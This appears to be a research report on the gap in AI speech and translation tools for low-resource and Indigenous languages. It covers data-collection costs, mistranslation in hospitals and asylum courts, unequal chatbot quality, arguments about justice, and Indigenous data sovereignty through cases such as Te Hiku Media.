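Baniwa got a score similar to Paiwan's with a fraction of the speech, but its test was much easier. Its recordings come from a dictionary project and last 1.4 seconds on average, so most are single words. The 37.5% is the best of three checks on about 70 clips, and is only two or three words better than the final check's 40%. The Taiwanese recordings are longer, but they are of native speakers reading textbooks aloud. Neither result shows how well Whisper would transcribe a conversation.

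Fine-tuning on a few hours of speech turned useless transcripts into ones that were about two-thirds right, while fine-tuning on thousands of sentence pairs produced mostly bad translations. This is probably because Whisper can already turn sounds into letters and mainly has to learn a new spelling system. Each sound occurs many times in an hour of speech, and the model can spell an unfamiliar word from its sound. In Baniwa, only 7.5% of characters were wrong, so many of the wrong words were close to right. A translation model has no similar way to handle an unknown word. Lin and colleagues' Atayal reviewers found that NLLB skipped such words or replaced them, often with the Mandarin for "child" or "grass".

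### What a large recording project buys

African Next Voices shows how much speech data funders can get for languages with many speakers. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a Gates Foundation grant of $2.2 million for 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. That is about $240 per hour of speech, or $120,000 per language for 500 hours. The full cost was higher because Meta also contributed funding, according to Keren and colleagues. Some of the data will also be unusable. *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a speech benchmark, kept about 90% of the test samples it checked from this project and a Google-funded one.

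*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part, which has 3,000 hours of recordings in seven languages from 2,353 speakers. Recruits passed a voice test and an identity check, then recorded themselves at home, sometimes reading prepared sentences and sometimes answering questions such as which fruit they like best and why. Trained annotators transcribed the recordings. Contributors' pay differed by language, but the paper doesn't list the rates. IsiZulu has 503 hours from 482 people, and isiNdebele has 252 hours from 104.

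Whisper's WER was 223% in Setswana and 190% in Xitsonga before fine-tuning, and 13% and 12% afterwards. The researchers also trained it on smaller amounts of speech. Averaged over the seven languages, the WER was 26.9% with 50 hours, 19.6% with 150 and 17.9% with 250. At $240 an hour, going from 50 to 150 hours costs $24,000 and removes about seven errors per hundred words. The next 100 hours cost the same and remove fewer than two. The model went through each set only once, so the larger sets also gave it more training, and the extra speech may account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest.

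The kind of speech mattered at least as much. A model trained on an older South African collection of read sentences had a WER of 14% on that collection but 71% on the new recordings. A model trained on the new recordings had a WER of 24% on them and 29% on the older ones.

A full set of language tools costs far more than a speech corpus. The IDB report by Lucas and colleagues gives no estimate of the budget for training AI in an Indigenous language, but it cites ILENIA as a precedent. This Spanish programme collected text and speech, adapted existing models and built translators, assistants and speech recognisers. The report gives a total of €7 million over 36 months, although the sums it lists add up to €7.5 million: €3 million for Catalan, €2 million each for Basque and Galician, and €0.5 million for Valencian.

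Applying these sums to an Indigenous language assumes that it has what Catalan and Basque had at the start, including plenty of digital text, a settled spelling and universities already working on language technology. The same tools would probably cost more in Quechua, because someone would first have to create much of the text.

### From 612 recorded hours to a usable transcript

Bambara, a language of Mali with more than 15 million first- and second-language speakers, joined African Next Voices later. Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, report how much of the recorded speech remained after each step. Helpers used a phone app to record 512 people talking about familiar subjects such as health and farming.

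| Stage | Hours | Share of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 612 | 100% |
| Speech left after a program cut out silences | 423 | 69% |
| Clips of at least one second | 371 | 61% |
| Clips with a transcript that a person had corrected | 159 | 26% |
| Clips used to train the recogniser | 98 | 16% |

Recording was quick compared with transcription. The team measured the transcription work in a separate study, *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025). Ten transcribers spent a month correcting drafts from a speech recogniser, and each hour of speech took them about 36 hours of work. Three of them needed about 30 hours when they were observed in an office, away from the power cuts and poor internet connections of working at home. English transcription usually takes 3 to 6 hours per hour of speech. The main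 difficulty is that few people write Bambara, since Malian schools teach in French. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years.

After the team fine-tuned the recogniser on 98 corrected hours, its drafts improved and the time needed to correct an hour of speech fell to about 17 hours. Practice may explain part of the drop. At these rates, correcting 98 hours of speech takes between 1,700 and 3,500 hours of work, or roughly one to two years for one full-time transcriber.

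The recogniser's WER fell from 45.5% to 28.6% on similar recordings, slightly better than the 30 to 40% that the makers of India's SraVaani call usable. On a harder test that included street interviews and radio, it fell only from 47.1% to 38.1%. The training recordings were unusually clean, and transcribers had replaced French words with a tag, although Bambara speakers often mix in French. Native speakers slightly preferred the output of a sister model trained on everyday speech, even though its WER on the harder test was higher. The new recogniser is useful for drafting transcripts but would do poorly on an ordinary conversation in Bamako.

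### When there are almost no speakers left

Money can solve much of the problem in Bambara, because more of its speakers can learn to write it. In a language without an established writing system, each minute of speech takes a trained linguist 30 minutes to two hours, according to estimates cited by Diarra and colleagues. At that rate, 50 hours of speech, the smallest amount in the South African experiment, would take 1,500 to 6,000 hours.

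Wardaman, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, had two full speakers in 2025. For *WARDEN*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 420 audio and video files from fieldwork that began in 1976, but only about six hours of speech with matching transcripts and translations. Fine-tuning reduced Whisper's word error rate from 162% to 64%, or to 52% when the researchers started from Whisper's settings for Sundanese, an Indonesian language with similar sounds.

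They then fine-tuned a small language model to translate these faulty transcripts into English, with matching entries from a Wardaman dictionary in the prompt. The model reached a BLEU score of 12.4, compared with 7.5 for GPT-5 with the same entries and no fine-tuning. As in Kalamang, the dictionary helped, since the fine-tuned model scored only 6.1 without it. With correct transcripts it scored 16.4, so better speech recognition alone would not have made the translations good. One sentence that means "I am coming and talking about the moon" came out as "I am here talking language, moon."

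The system might help a linguist find a passage in the archive, but half the words in its transcripts are wrong, so a person would have to check every line. Very few people can do that for Wardaman. A larger budget could pay people to transcribe more of the old recordings, but only while someone who understands them can still help.

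## From unequal performance to unequal access

A faulty Wardaman transcript does little harm if a linguist checks it line by line. Poor performance becomes a problem of access when people rely on unchecked output, or when they go without help that speakers of other languages get. Hospitals and courts may act on bad translations, and users may get worse answers or pay more for them. Some may avoid AI or stop using their own language with it. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but mostly in national languages such as Somali, Swahili and Zulu. For the Indigenous languages of the Americas, most claims about harm are still inferences from those results.

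### Mistranslation in hospitals, asylum cases and courts

The best measurements come from health care. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) studied 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital gave families at discharge. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other translators, who didn't know which version they were reading, then scored 148 short sections. The table shows the share of sections with an error likely to delay, impair or harm a child's care.

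| Language | Azure AI Translator | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one case, the program translated an instruction about checking a child's feeding tube as one about a "test tube". The scores record the harm that translators expected, not injuries, because families never received the program's translations. The Chinese result also shows that a program can be unsafe for hospital use even in a language with plenty of online text.

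Azure AI Translator is a conventional translation program, and newer models may do better. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 by having them translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back into English. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955) scored about the same as Spanish (0.954).

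These results are encouraging but less solid than the Seattle ones, because no speaker of the languages read the translations. Professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same scale, below most of the models, which suggests that the score reflects closeness to the English wording as well as translation quality. A second measure compared the models' output with professional translations, and the low-resource languages scored lower on it, at 0.84 against 0.88. The documents were also standard leaflets on cancer and vaccines, which are easier to translate than the instructions hospitals hand out.

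Spoken translation still looked poor in early 2026. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack et al., 2026) tested translations of 14 passages of doctors' speech into six languages. A clinician found medically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's translations and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese but 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The sample is small, and the clinician judged English back-translations by other translators, which may have introduced some of the errors.

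None of these three studies includes an Indigenous language of the Americas, so they don't show how often such a tool would mislead a Mixtec-speaking patient. Yet in a survey cited by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, 57% of US physicians were using AI translation or planned to within a year. US rules require a human to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential, but few hospitals will have a reviewer who reads Mixtec.

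The evidence on asylum consists mainly of individual cases. In Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), a translator describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who lost her case in a US court because her written application did not match her interviews. In a follow-up to that investigation, the broadcaster PBS interviewed a translator who had seen a program turn "I" into "we" in a statement in Dari, another Afghan language. Such a small mistake can matter because many asylum seekers have no evidence except their own account, and officials may treat an inconsistency as a sign of lying.

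Similar failures occur in large, well-resourced languages such as Portuguese. A translator told the news service Context that an AI app had put the wrong city and state into a Brazilian's asylum papers and reversed some sentences. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a man whom police arrested after software translated a greeting as a threat. Courts are beginning to deal with the problem. According to Lee (2026), a British immigration tribunal considered in *AA v SOSHD* how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated.

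Most of these accounts come from translators and interpreters, who see failures firsthand but compete with the software and rarely hear about cases where it worked. The accounts show that the harm happens, but not how often.

*Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) reports that between 2000 and mid-2025, US immigration courts rejected 83% of asylum claims from speakers of K'iche', 86% from speakers of K'anjob'al and 87% from speakers of Q'eqchi', all Mayan languages. The rate was 74% for Spanish speakers and 58% overall. For speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, it was 50%. Becker attributes this lower rate to the many Mam speakers who apply in San Francisco, where judges rejected 19% of claims in 2023, compared with 48% nationally.

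The rates therefore reflect where people apply as well as what they speak. Legal help differs too. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Q'eqchi' speakers had a lawyer 39% of the time, compared with 79% for Mandarin speakers. These figures don't measure the effect of AI, but they show where demand for it will be strongest. Courts struggle most to find interpreters for languages like Q'eqchi', the same languages that software translates worst.

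### Worse answers, sometimes at a higher price

People who ask a chatbot for advice in a smaller language may also get a worse answer, and how much worse depends on the model. *HealMed* (2026) tested the medical knowledge of 14 models in six better-resourced languages and in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Pairs of medical experts corrected the translations of its 1,000 English questions into eight languages.

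| | Five proprietary models | Nine open-weight and medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 79% to 84% | 60% at best |
| Drop from the better-resourced languages | 2 to 6 points | about 10 to 27 points |

Three of the nine models were specialised in medicine, but they did no better across languages than the general ones. A likely reason is that medical training text is even more uneven across languages than general text. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* describes a medical collection of 25.5 billion tokens that contains only six languages, all widely spoken.

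Free-text answers showed the same divide. GPT-5.4 did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others. Across ten models, eight of them open-weight or medical, an AI judge gave a poor overall score to 10% of English answers and 60% of Zulu answers. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were at least partly in the wrong language. The people most exposed to bad answers are therefore those who depend on free or open-weight models, including patients of clinics that run their own models to keep records private.

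Answers also contain less information in some languages. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) measured how many expected key terms appeared in answers from Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version included 97% of them in English, 77% in Hindi and 69% in Hebrew. The 8-billion version included 94%, 51% and 27%. A user who sees only the Hebrew answer can't tell what it leaves out, so this harm is harder to notice than an obvious mistake.

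AI judges may score some languages more harshly than others. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested for this after finding consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The test translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers scored lower because they were weaker, not because the judge was harsher on Hindi.

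Some users pay more for these worse answers because many languages need more tokens to say the same thing. The extra cost is easy to measure, but its effect on use is not. A person using a free chatbot never sees the cost, while the developer of a health app in Swahili pays it on every request and may respond by charging more, choosing a weaker model or dropping the language.

### Lower use, and pressure to switch language

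The main evidence on adoption comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in each country. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) groups 147 countries by their main national language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% in the rest. The low-resource-language countries are also poorer and less connected. Adjusting for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population reduces the gap to 2.1 percentage points, a little under a fifth of its original size.

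Misra and colleagues describe this as about 20% lower AI use. More exactly, they estimate that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, rather than 10%, an increase of 21% with a plausible range of 4% to 38%.

The estimate is fragile. Two of the four statistical methods the researchers used gave ranges that just included zero. They adjusted for income but not for schooling or literacy, which also affect who uses a chatbot. They also sorted countries roughly, counting Benin as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource even though French is the official language of both. However, they report similar or larger gaps when they sorted the countries in other ways.

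For Indigenous languages, the bigger problem is that national figures don't count their speakers separately. Bolivia is classed as a high-resource country because of Spanish, so the study counts a Quechua-speaking farmer there in the comparison group. The study supports the claim that language holds back adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, but it provides no evidence on whether adoption differs between Quechua and Spanish speakers in the same country.

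*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free chatbot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, far more users wrote mainly in English than the number of English speakers would suggest, and African languages were almost absent. People used most other languages less than a hundredth as often as English when models scored below about 65 in them on a standard knowledge test. Above that level, use rose with the score.

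This pattern is consistent with people switching to English because the chatbot is bad at their own language, but Daepp and Slaughter stress that they cannot show the cause. Early users in poorer countries were often students, who may prefer English for schoolwork, and the 2024 models were much weaker than today's. They suggest watching what people do when a better model arrives. If people return to their own language, poor quality was probably the reason they left it. They also warn that wider use could bring more harm, because models' safety behaviour has tended to be weaker in low-resource languages.

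Pressure to switch languages is well documented in dealings with officials. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group that campaigns on the issue, says asylum seekers often feel they must give interviews in a common language they speak poorly. Mission Local describes a speaker of a Mayan language whose first lawyer consulted him and wrote his asylum claim in Spanish. The claim left out key details of his persecution as an Indigenous person.

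It is still only a fear that chatbots push families to abandon their language. Khanna and Li predict a loop in which poor tools discourage people from writing their language online, which leaves less text to train the next model, until young people conclude that they need the dominant language to earn a living. Each step is plausible, but their data come from a single point in time and can't show whether the loop is happening.

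### Four standards of equitable access

Companies, researchers and communities often mean different things by equitable access. Four standards cover most of the differences.

| Standard | Question | How a tool can meet it and still fail speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Being listed | Does the tool accept the language? | Whisper lists Amharic, yet its transcripts can contain more errors than words |
| Equal quality | Is the help as good as in English or Spanish? | The good version may be too expensive |
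| Equal price | Does the same help cost the same in money and time? | The answers may be equally cheap but much worse |
| Power to refuse or shape | Could speakers have stopped the tool or changed it? | A community may fully control a tool that works badly |

Listing a language as supported is the easiest standard to meet and the one that companies advertise. Showing equal quality requires testing in the language itself and deciding what "equal" means. It could mean help that is as good as in English, or help that is good enough for the purpose. The second is easier to reach and often matters more, since a patient's instructions must be correct but need not be elegant.

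Equal quality and equal price can conflict. GPT-5.5 needs its more expensive reasoning setting to do its best in Quechua but not in German, so a company that offered the same cheap setting in both languages would charge the same price for worse quality in Quechua.

The power to refuse or shape a technology is a different kind of standard because it concerns who makes the decisions. Te Hiku Media met it by writing its own Māori test and deciding that the speech of elders mattered most. Indigenous data sovereignty, Indigenous peoples' claim to govern data about them, falls under the same standard.

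All four standards assume that people can get online. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connection or computing they would need to use AI. Roy and Roy cite figures showing that 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in the country's cities. For many rural Bengali speakers, a program that ran offline on a cheap phone would be more useful than a better model that needed an internet connection.

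### The argument that the gap is unjust

An unequal result is not always an unfair one. The case for calling this gap unjust has five premises:

1. AI tools are becoming a way to get things people need, such as medical information, schooling and help with official forms.
2. The tools give some people less because of the language they speak.
3. Those people did not choose this and cannot easily avoid it.
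4. Developers and governments could narrow the gap at reasonable cost.
5. When an inequality in something people need is avoidable and not their own doing, it is unjust.

The first premise gets stronger every year. Daepp and Slaughter found that schooling was already the most common use of AI in most countries in 2024, especially in poor ones. Evidence for the second is strong for open-weight models but weaker for the best proprietary ones, at least in languages the size of Zulu. The good results in Maltese and the choice to invest in Korean and Arabic support the fourth.

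The fifth premise is a moral claim, and people disagree about whom it binds. The argument is strongest against public bodies that use these tools, because hospitals, schools and courts already have a duty to treat people equally and do not lose it by buying software. It is weaker against a company that runs a private chatbot. The company could reply, with some force, that it owes nothing to people it has never offered to serve, just as a publisher need not print in every language.

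The third premise is harder to defend for bilingual speakers. Many people who speak an Indigenous language also speak Spanish or English, and can use the tools that work better in those languages. Someone equally fluent in both languages loses little information by doing so. But many bilingual people are not equally fluent, like the man whose lawyer wrote his claim in Spanish. Roy and Roy cite an experiment in which 294 students learned less from academic material in a foreign language than from the same material in their own.

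Fully bilingual speakers may still have a complaint, but a different one. Each activity that works only in Spanish is one fewer in which people use Quechua, so the community loses something even if no individual goes without an answer. Calling that loss an injustice requires a further premise, that communities have a claim to keep their languages usable in modern life. Many people accept this, but it doesn't follow from the other five premises. Daepp and Slaughter also caution that treating the gap as a matter of users' skills puts the burden on users to learn a larger language.

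Older people who speak only an Indigenous language have the greatest need, yet a chatbot is often the wrong remedy for them. Some cannot read, and many have no suitable device. They are more likely to meet AI when a clinic or court uses it to talk to them. The clinic owes them reliable communication, and in the test by Feinberg and colleagues, a trained interpreter provided that far more often than an app. The injustice for these speakers is the lack of a language service, which software may or may not be able to supply. There is a risk that offices will buy software instead of hiring interpreters. President Trump already weakened that alternative in March 2025 by revoking the order that had required federal agencies to provide meaningful access for people with limited English.

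The fourth premise is harder to defend for a language with 200 speakers. At the African Next Voices price, 500 hours of speech cost about $120,000, which is under two cents per speaker for Quechua and $600 per speaker for the smaller language. Every speaker of the smaller language, including infants, would have to record two and a half hours. If a funder spent the same amount per speaker on the smaller language as on Quechua, it would get about $3.40 in total.

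Equal spending per person would give the smallest communities almost nothing, and equal quality is impossible to achieve. A more defensible rule would guarantee every community some help towards an achievable goal of its choice, such as a searchable archive of its elders' recordings. Communities would still have a just claim to a fair share of help, but not to an equally good chatbot.

Some communities do not want AI tools in their languages. If the lack of a tool were itself the injustice, a company could remedy it by building one against the community's wishes, which is hard to accept. The argument makes more sense as a claim about opportunity, that people suffer an injustice when they want the help and cannot get it. Even then, a community's wishes can conflict with a member's needs. Suppose a council refuses all AI in its language, and a member who speaks nothing else needs to understand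 a doctor tonight. No definition of equitable access settles whether the community's power to refuse or the member's need should come first.

Finally, a fluent but unreliable system may be worse than none. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that even smooth output in a low-resource language can contain errors that people who don't speak the language cannot detect. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *B* the benefit of a right one, *q* the chance that nobody notices a wrong one, and *H* the harm it then does. On average, using the system is better than going without if:

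*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*

If we assume for the Seattle results that families notice none of the errors, *q* is 1. In Spanish, 93% of sections had no serious error, so the program was worth using unless a bad section did more than 13 times as much harm as a good one did good. In Somali, only 8% of sections had no serious error, so the program was worth using only if a good section did at least 11 times as much good as a bad one did harm, which is hard to believe of medical instructions.

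The value of *B* depends on what people would have instead. The program adds little if a professional translation is available the same day, but it may add a great deal if the alternative is an English leaflet. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites evidence that any language help improves understanding compared with improvised efforts, and that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring. This reassurance is weak evidence of benefit, since patients usually cannot check the translation, and false confidence makes an unnoticed error more likely. Listing languages like Somali in the Seattle test could leave their speakers worse off, especially if a receptionist sees the language in a menu and stops looking for an interpreter.

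### Colonial history or market size

Khanna and Li argued in October 2025 that developers and governments didn't narrow the gap, if they could have, because the inequality is structural. In their account, it results from how institutions work rather than from anyone's oversight, and its roots are colonial. Colonial governments ranked European languages above local ones, and later institutions built keyboards, search engines and rules for online encyclopedias around the same languages. Khanna and Li think "low-resource" makes a political outcome sound natural and that "under-resourced" is more accurate.

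They describe the result as *epistemic injustice*, a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed in a 2007 book for wrongs done to people as knowers. It has two forms. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

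Khanna and Li see testimonial injustice when a model handles a message in Swahili less well than the same message in English, and hermeneutical injustice when a model's training text lacks the words to discuss a subject in Zulu. Neither case closely fits Fricker's definitions. A model that misreads Swahili isn't prejudiced about the writer's honesty, and Zulu speakers may use the missing words every day.

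The concept fits the asylum cases much better. When a court disbelieves a refugee because a program changed "I" to "we", she loses credibility because of her language. Becker describes the same thing happening without software, when judges doubt Indigenous applicants whose way of telling a story doesn't follow the question-and-answer pattern of a hearing.

Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages on their presence online and their strength in daily life, which they measured by the number of speakers and whether parents pass the language on. They call about 2,000 of these languages (27%) "Invisible Giants" because they are strong in daily life but nearly absent from the web, and describe them as languages "with millions of speakers".

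That figure can't be right if it means millions of speakers each. Ethnologue, which Khanna and Li use for speaker numbers, has counted only about 400 languages with at least a million native speakers, and that includes English, Spanish and other languages with a strong online presence. The mistake comes from the definition, which counts any language that scores in the top half of the list as strong, even though the typical language has only some thousands of speakers. Elsewhere, Khanna and Li accurately describe the 2,000 languages as "collectively spoken by millions". The category is still useful because it shows that many languages children are learning at home barely exist online.

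The rival explanation is economic. A company deciding whether to support a language weighs the cost against what its speakers might spend, so a million people with high incomes count for more than ten million with low ones. Speakers who will accept an English or Spanish version give the company no further reason to support their own language. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, Daniel Gerszon Mahler points out that the languages of rich countries are well represented online, while those of poorer countries are not, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Bengali is the clearest example. Roy and Roy treat its poor support as proof that the size of a language is no explanation, but this rules out only the number of speakers, not their spending power.

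Khanna and Li's map cannot separate the colonial explanation from the economic one, because most former colonies are also poorer than the countries that ruled them. Two exceptions favour the economic explanation. Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945 but is now rich, and its language is well supported. Ethiopia was never a colony, apart from a few years of Italian occupation, but it is poor, and models do badly in Amharic. Yet markets alone can't explain why Basque and Icelandic are well supported, since they have too few speakers to attract much investment. Governments there could afford to fund the work that companies would not, and did so.

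The economic explanation also takes today's incomes and language habits as given, though colonial rule helped to shape both. This matters most for Indigenous languages in rich countries. Inuktitut and Navajo have few speakers, most of whom also know English, partly because Canadian and American schools spent decades punishing children for speaking such languages. Companies therefore see almost no market for tools in them. Economic growth may eventually bring better tools in Bengali, but it won't do the same for Inuktitut, whose speakers already live in one of the richest countries.

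## Who decides how language data is used

A company that adds Māori or Inuktitut to its products needs recordings and text that members of the community made, often for a different purpose. Speakers can therefore have good reason to object, even if the tool works and the company expects little profit from it.

### How closing the gap can wrong a community

ChatGPT and Claude answer fluently in the standard Māori of schools and television, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article republished by Telkom University (2026). The article also reports that developers scraped text and audio from Māori communities and academics without permission. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, accepts that the models work well but objects that Māori had no input and do not own the output.

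Consent to one use does not cover every later use. An elder who spoke on local radio in 1995 agreed to a broadcast, not to having the recording used to train a chatbot. Musicians have a similar complaint. *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* (Husband, 2026) describes reports that AI companies used well-known New Zealand and Australian songs without permission.

Some speech is meant only for certain people. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, by Te Hiku Media (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika), cites a warning that outsiders who collect information about religious ceremonies or hunting practices may intrude on a community or even harm it. A program that copies web pages can't tell whether a genealogy is restricted, and a model trained on it may repeat it to anyone who asks. Māori custom distinguishes restricted things (*tapu*) from unrestricted ones (*noa*). Māori data principles from 2018, reproduced in The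 Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, leave it to Māori to decide which data is *tapu* and which is *noa*.

Communities may also have to pay for their own knowledge. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a November 2026 workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who warned that companies will turn Māori data into products and "sell it back to our own people". The sums may be small in a language with few speakers, but a community that depends on an outside product has no say if the company raises the price or withdraws the product.

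### Indigenous data sovereignty

*Indigenous data sovereignty* is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data from and about them, including recordings of their languages, under their own laws and customs. Unlike privacy law, which mainly protects identifiable individuals, data sovereignty belongs to a people, and under the 2018 Māori principles collective rights sometimes come before individual ones. The claim is also made outside New Zealand. Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* describes a September 2026 lecture in Mexico by Manuel Mager Hois, who works on language technology for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. He asked who creates language data, who keeps it, who may use it and whether the community has a real part in those decisions.

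The CARE principles are the best-known statement of the claim. According to ELOKA, an Arctic data project, Indigenous data specialists drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018. They complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR encourages sharing but does not address who has the right to decide whether to share. The table summarises the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* and adds an example for each.

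| Principle | Meaning | Illustration for a set of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the data | The community gets a transcription tool as well as a research paper |
| Authority to control | Others respect their right to control it | A tribal body can refuse a company's request |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data share how it supports self-determination | A university reports back and trains local staff |
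| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Researchers leave out a ceremony even if it would improve the model |

The CARE principles are guidance for researchers and institutions and have no legal force of their own. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, carries more political weight. Article 31 recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and the intellectual property in it. Article 13 covers the right to revitalise languages and pass them on, and Article 18 covers the right to take part in decisions. Article 11 calls on states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. A United Nations statement on AI lists this kind of consent and Indigenous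 data sovereignty among the principles that must guide the technology.

The Declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall mainly on states. A community can cite it to press its government for a law, but can't use the Declaration alone to sue a company for copying a radio archive.

Some communities have therefore written licences that set conditions for using their data. Te Hiku Media's licence, the Kaitiakitanga License, is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under it, the station holds recordings as a guardian rather than an owner, and any benefit from them must return to the people they came from. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on data ethics, has proposed five more licences modelled on it. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) introduced another for a collection of speech in isiXhosa, a South African language with more than 9 million speakers. This licence keeps control with the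 community, gives researchers broad access and sets out how commercial users can gain access.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media has gone further than most communities in putting these ideas into practice. It began in December 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia and belongs to five tribes of New Zealand's far north. It recorded elders and important community meetings from early on. On 30 May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station into digital work.

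In 2014 the station launched its own website for its archive. It was wary of "free" platforms because people who upload recordings to them give up some control. Google's terms, for example, let the company create derivative works from uploaded material, and the station's article says this may include training models that Google then sells. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a presentation from the station, advised other communities not to store their data on YouTube or Facebook.

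By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was slow, so it set out to build a speech recogniser with a grant awarded in 2018. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to record phrases. The station then invited the public to read phrases aloud under the Kaitiakitanga License. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech. Nobody had to transcribe these recordings because the speakers were reading from existing text. The station could then build the first speech recogniser for Māori, as Mahelona and Jones (2020) report in *Indigenous ASR*.

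*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Over the same period, the word error rate (WER) on the station's own test fell to 10%. The *IEEE Spectrum* article gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, but gives no details of how the station measured it.

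Controlling the recogniser also meant deciding what counted as an improvement. Leoni and colleagues describe a new version that had a lower WER but mishandled the northern dialect. Northern speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though they spell it the standard way. Earlier versions handled this, but the new one sometimes split such words, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*.

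The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter *h*. The language specialists refused to release the new version. The team fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that mixed Māori and English. An outside company that looked only at the word error rate would probably have released the faulty version.

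### The objection to Whisper

On 21 September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. By February 2023, four people at Te Hiku Media had published a critique, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result openly.

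OpenAI had not named the sources of the Māori audio. Nothing shows that it used Te Hiku's recordings, but the objection applies either way. Mahelona and colleagues argue that only Māori should profit from selling Māori language services, especially since non-Māori once tried to make the language extinct. In their view, Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant Siri speaks Māori, and Hawaiians should decide whether the learning app Duolingo teaches Hawaiian.

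They also warn that authoritarian governments could adapt Whisper to spy on Indigenous groups. This is a better argument for keeping any such tool under control than an objection to OpenAI in particular, since a government could do the same with a recogniser that a community had released openly.

The station could have benefited from Whisper. Mahelona and colleagues write that they were excited at first by the chance to adapt it into a bilingual model. According to a summary on the news aggregator Best of AI, they did so with their own data and got much better transcripts, but said that for ethical reasons they would not deploy such a model. Their refusal left speakers without whatever the adapted model did better.

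The station has not softened its position, but it works with outsiders on agreed terms. In September 2024, it reached an agreement with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, described in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (RNZ, 2024). The agreement covers only unrestricted recordings that RNZ had already broadcast. It bars financial gain from access to them and any reuse the two sides have not agreed to. It also provides for a review of how well the tools handle dialect and old names.

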